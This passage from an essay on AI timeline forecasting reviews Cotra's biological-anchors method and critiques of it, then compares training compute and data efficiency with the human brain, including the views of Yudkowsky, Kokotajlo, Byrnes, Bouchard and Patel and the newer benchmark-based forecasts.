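Crox then allowed for slower growth, tried scenarios ranging from 2026 to 2035, and settled on about 2030. The growth rates are measured, but his lower compute requirement is a judgement. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and calculated from this that full automation needs 2 × 10^32 FLOP, compared with Davidson's 10^36. He admits that the 2.5 percent is hard to ground in data. Better measurements therefore moved the date by about five years, and the rest of the shift depends on how much AI research one thinks the 2024 models could automate.

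The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated one assumption, that computing power would keep getting cheaper. If it does, a project could eventually afford even enough compute to rerun evolution. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that working out when the compute becomes affordable is still useful. nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers, and this turned out to matter more than the main objection.

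Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly argued that Cotra was too confident that AI wouldn't come early, because she gave a range for the compute that AI needs but single values for the rates of progress. Even people who agree on the anchor can get very different dates if their other inputs differ. In a discussion of the report, Rohin Shah and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo each put all their weight on the short-horizon anchor. Shah got a median of 2041 and Kokotajlo got 2031, though both thought they had changed the other inputs only modestly.

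The best reply to these critics is that forecasters can replace bad inputs, and that with better inputs the same method gives dates close to those many forecasters now favour. This agreement supports the method somewhat, but those forecasters could be wrong.

Alexander also takes METR's results as evidence against the short-horizon anchor, because models can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds. But METR's time horizon is a different measure from Cotra's effective horizon length, and a model trained on short samples may still be able to do long tasks.

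### Training runs larger than a lifetime

Some models have already been trained with more computation than Cotra's lifetime anchor, which was 10^24 FLOP before any adjustment. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the anchor, and that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26, or 500 times the anchor. Neither model has had an effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

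Cotra did not expect the raw figure to be enough. Her adjusted median for this anchor was 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which Grok 4 has probably also passed. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they improve about 240-fold in five years, making Grok 4's training equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. Cotra capped the improvement for this anchor at a hundredfold, which would still make it equivalent to 5 × 10^28. This hardly affects her overall forecast, because she gave the anchor a weight of only 5 percent and part of its range is above these figures. It is stronger evidence against the view that a lifetime's worth of computation is enough by itself.

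One explanation is that brains compute more than Carlsmith's central estimate. For Grok 4's training to equal a single lifetime of brain computation, the brain would have to do 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, five times the top of his range. If each neuron outside the cerebellum computes as much as a seven-layer network, a lifetime comes to about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. If the largest training runs keep growing 3.6 times a year, they would reach that around 2030, so this explanation should be testable fairly soon.

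Machines may instead learn less from each sample, and the counts of words in the previous section support this more directly. Take a model with five trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text, which are Patel's rough figures at the low end for data. Its training uses about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per token. By age 18, a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s has done about 3 × 10^15 FLOP for each of its 200 million words. So the model reads 100,000 times as many words but spends only a hundredth as much computation on each, and its total is about 1,000 times the brain's. (The brain is also doing many other things with that computation.)

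The gap in computation is therefore much smaller than the gap in data. A method that matched the brain on both would cut training compute by a factor of 1,000, or about three years of growth at the recent rate. But companies could already afford many such runs, so the date would depend on when somebody discovers the method, which can't be predicted from a trend in compute.

The missing part may also have little to do with the amount of computation. A system may need to act in the world and keep learning after its release, and no amount of training on a fixed body of text may substitute for that. Models have improved steadily as companies have spent more on training, which fits poorly with the strongest version of this idea. A weaker version, in which more compute helps but one or two abilities need something else, is harder to rule out. Grok 4 also learned about far more subjects than any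 person knows, so some of its 500 lifetimes went into breadth that a transformative model might not need.

### Whether the brain constrains a different design

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects using biological comparisons to forecast when AI will arrive. He argues through imagined conversations with forecasters, beginning with Moravec in 1988. He thinks we can't infer what a machine with a different design will need from the resources that a brain or evolution used, and he expects new methods to make the calculations irrelevant. He thinks we can predict that someone will eventually build general AI, because brains show that the problem has a solution, but that people can almost never predict when a new technology will arrive until it is about two years away.

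Karnofsky replied that much of this criticism was aimed at assumptions about how people will develop transformative AI that Cotra's report explicitly doesn't make. Even if AI isn't designed like a brain, the brain can provide a rough upper limit on the computation needed to run it. If some program can do a brain's work with 10^15 FLOP/s, no more than that is needed, but we can't infer from this limit how long it will take to find the program.

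So far, the new methods haven't been necessary. Alexander counts two sharp changes in the trends. The size of training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra knew about, and the length of tasks that models can do began to grow faster around 2024, when companies had models reason at length before answering. He doesn't think either was the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind.

Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, however. He would be right if existing methods worked sooner than Cotra thought or if someone found better ones, since either could bring AI before 2050. He gave few dates, but *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier review on Astral Codex Ten, mentions that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

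In 2021, Kokotajlo criticized the common argument that AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, efficient and poorly understood. He replied that evolution produces complicated and efficient designs even when a crude one would work, so the brain would look just as mysterious if AI were easy to build.

Kokotajlo compares AI with flight. In 1900, a sceptic could have pointed out that birds soar for long distances without flapping and that nobody knew how they did it. Kokotajlo guessed that the key factor was an engine's power-to-weight ratio. He had the historical data collected and found that people first flew around the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure. He infers that a brain-sized network trained for as long as a human lifetime might be a similar milestone for AI. Companies haven't yet reached that milestone as he defined it. Grok 4 passed the lifetime figure in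 total computation, but even a model with five trillion parameters has only a twentieth as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

Kokotajlo calls this weak evidence because it's a single case and he may have picked a favourable one. He also illustrated his point with a crude aircraft that he thought would fly with strong enough engines, but later learned that it would have been unstable. He says this mistake made him take more seriously the possibility that AI still lacks important insights.

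His criticism doesn't rule out a better argument based on the brain. Such an argument would have to show that transformative AI needs a particular property of the brain, and that engineers won't work out how to produce it soon after they have enough compute. He thinks data efficiency is one of the few properties that might meet both conditions.

### One gap, several forecasts

Byrnes takes the gap in data as a sign that the brain uses a much better learning algorithm than today's AI does. He guesses that once someone finds it, a single gaming graphics card could run and even train a human-level AI. On this view, human-level AI could arrive suddenly, and people who base their forecasts on the size of data centres would have no warning.

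But an algorithm can need little data and still use a lot of computation. A card that does 10^14 FLOP/s would take about 320 years to perform the 10^24 FLOP in the raw lifetime figure. Byrnes therefore also has to assume that the brain's useful computation is far below Carlsmith's central estimate, or that the new algorithm needs much less computation than the brain's. He says his low figure comes mainly from his views about how much the brain computes, and only partly from sample efficiency.

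Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, puts the chance of general AI before the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. Bouchard argues that a general intelligence has to learn quickly because the world keeps changing, and uses StarCraft as the main example. By Bouchard's count, AlphaStar played for 60,000 years, while a professional who had spent every waking hour on the game until age 35 would have played for 23 years, and so would have learned more than 2,500 times as fast. (The estimate of 13,300 years in an earlier section would reduce this to about 600 times.) Some top players also suspect that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because its opponents met it repeatedly and learned its weaknesses, while it could not learn theirs.

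Bouchard also argues that more data and compute can't make up for slow learning. There are hardly any recordings of psychotherapy or closed-door negotiations, for example, so a system that needs thousands of times more examples than a person will never have enough.

This is a good argument about skills that have little training data, but it doesn't support such extreme odds. It assumes that nobody will greatly improve learning efficiency within seven years, and that learning a skill from scratch is the right measure of how fast a trained model adapts. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the second assumption, at least for short games with fixed rules.

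Byrnes considers his view and Bouchard's compatible, since both think that current algorithms lack something fundamental. They disagree about how soon someone might supply it, and the size of the gap isn't enough to determine that.

Patel accepts that the gap is huge but doesn't think it will prevent AI from doing a lot of office work. Many of an accountant's or analyst's tasks are common enough that a company can train a model on them directly and spread the cost over billions of uses. He doesn't think this works for every job. Software engineers, for example, often face problems far from anything in a model's training data. He would bet that demand for engineers will be higher in 2028 than now, largely because AI will complement their work.

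According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. He leaves open whether systems that learn so inefficiently can do that research. His forecast for office work assumes that enough of it is predictable, but a forecast of anything more general depends on whether such systems can do AI research.

The 2026 LessWrong essay that compiled many of the game results argues that most of the gap in sample efficiency between people and AI disappears once we count what people already know, what they see and hear, and how large their brains are. Known methods, such as letting a model practise inside its own predictions, could close much of the rest, but they usually save data by using more computation. The author therefore doesn't expect human-level AI to be trained on a gaming card, but doesn't expect a long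 wait for a missing idea either. Even if AI always needed a hundred times as much data as people, that wouldn't prevent rapid automation, because a trained model can be copied and each copy needs only the computation to run it.

This forecast depends on methods that work in Atari and Minecraft also working in open-ended settings, which nobody has yet shown on a large scale. The argument from size is weaker than the essay suggests, because under the scaling formulas in the previous section, even unlimited parameters would reduce the data a leading model needs by less than a factor of ten. The author gives about a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from two years of varied driving. That experiment would be far more informative than another comparison between a teenager and Waymo's fleet.

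### Cats, squirrels and current forecasts

Two researchers use animals as benchmarks without estimating any FLOP/s. In May 2024, Yann LeCun wrote that before urgently working out how to control AI much smarter than people, we need "the beginning of a hint" of a design for something smarter than a house cat. Richard Sutton told Patel in a 2025 interview that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is only a thin layer on top.

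Neither statement contains a date. They support a late forecast only if we assume that AI must match a cat or a squirrel before it can transform the world, and that matching one will take a long time. The first assumption is doubtful because, as Moravec's predictions about robots showed, machines haven't gained abilities in the order in which they evolved in animals.

There is also no agreed test for whether an AI is as smart as a cat. In one online discussion, a forecaster argued that an OpenAI program able to make diamond tools in Minecraft was more capable than a cat in the ways that matter for general AI. Others objected that a cat can learn new tricks from a patient trainer and copes with a far more varied world. The forecaster withdrew a claim that the program played as well as human experts, but neither side could suggest a task that would settle the question about cats.

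The main forecasting models now make little use of comparisons with animals. Davidson's model and Epoch's later GATE model took their training requirements from Cotra's method, so they inherited her assumptions about the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, instead extends the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it will take to automate coding. The paper argues that benchmark trends are now better evidence about this requirement than comparisons with the human brain. It still credits the older method with a surprisingly good record, since Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used it around 2000 to predict general AI in the late 2020s.

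Davidson's model still includes some animal evidence. He considered seven things when estimating how much more compute it takes to automate all tasks than to automate a few, and one was how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. Crox kept Davidson's central estimate of a millionfold increase between automating 1 percent and 100 percent of tasks, and used it to calculate a new training requirement from the AI of 2024. Crox's date of about 2030 therefore still depends slightly on comparisons between species.

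In the newer forecast, sample efficiency is mainly a reason to adjust the result. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because the model leaves out a possible shortage of data. Kokotajlo finds most claims about the limits of current AI unconvincing, but he thinks it's plausible that models can't keep learning on the job and that they need too much data. As of December 2025, he thought human-level data efficiency might be only a few years away, but he also wouldn't have been surprised if AI had covered only a small fraction of the distance to it.
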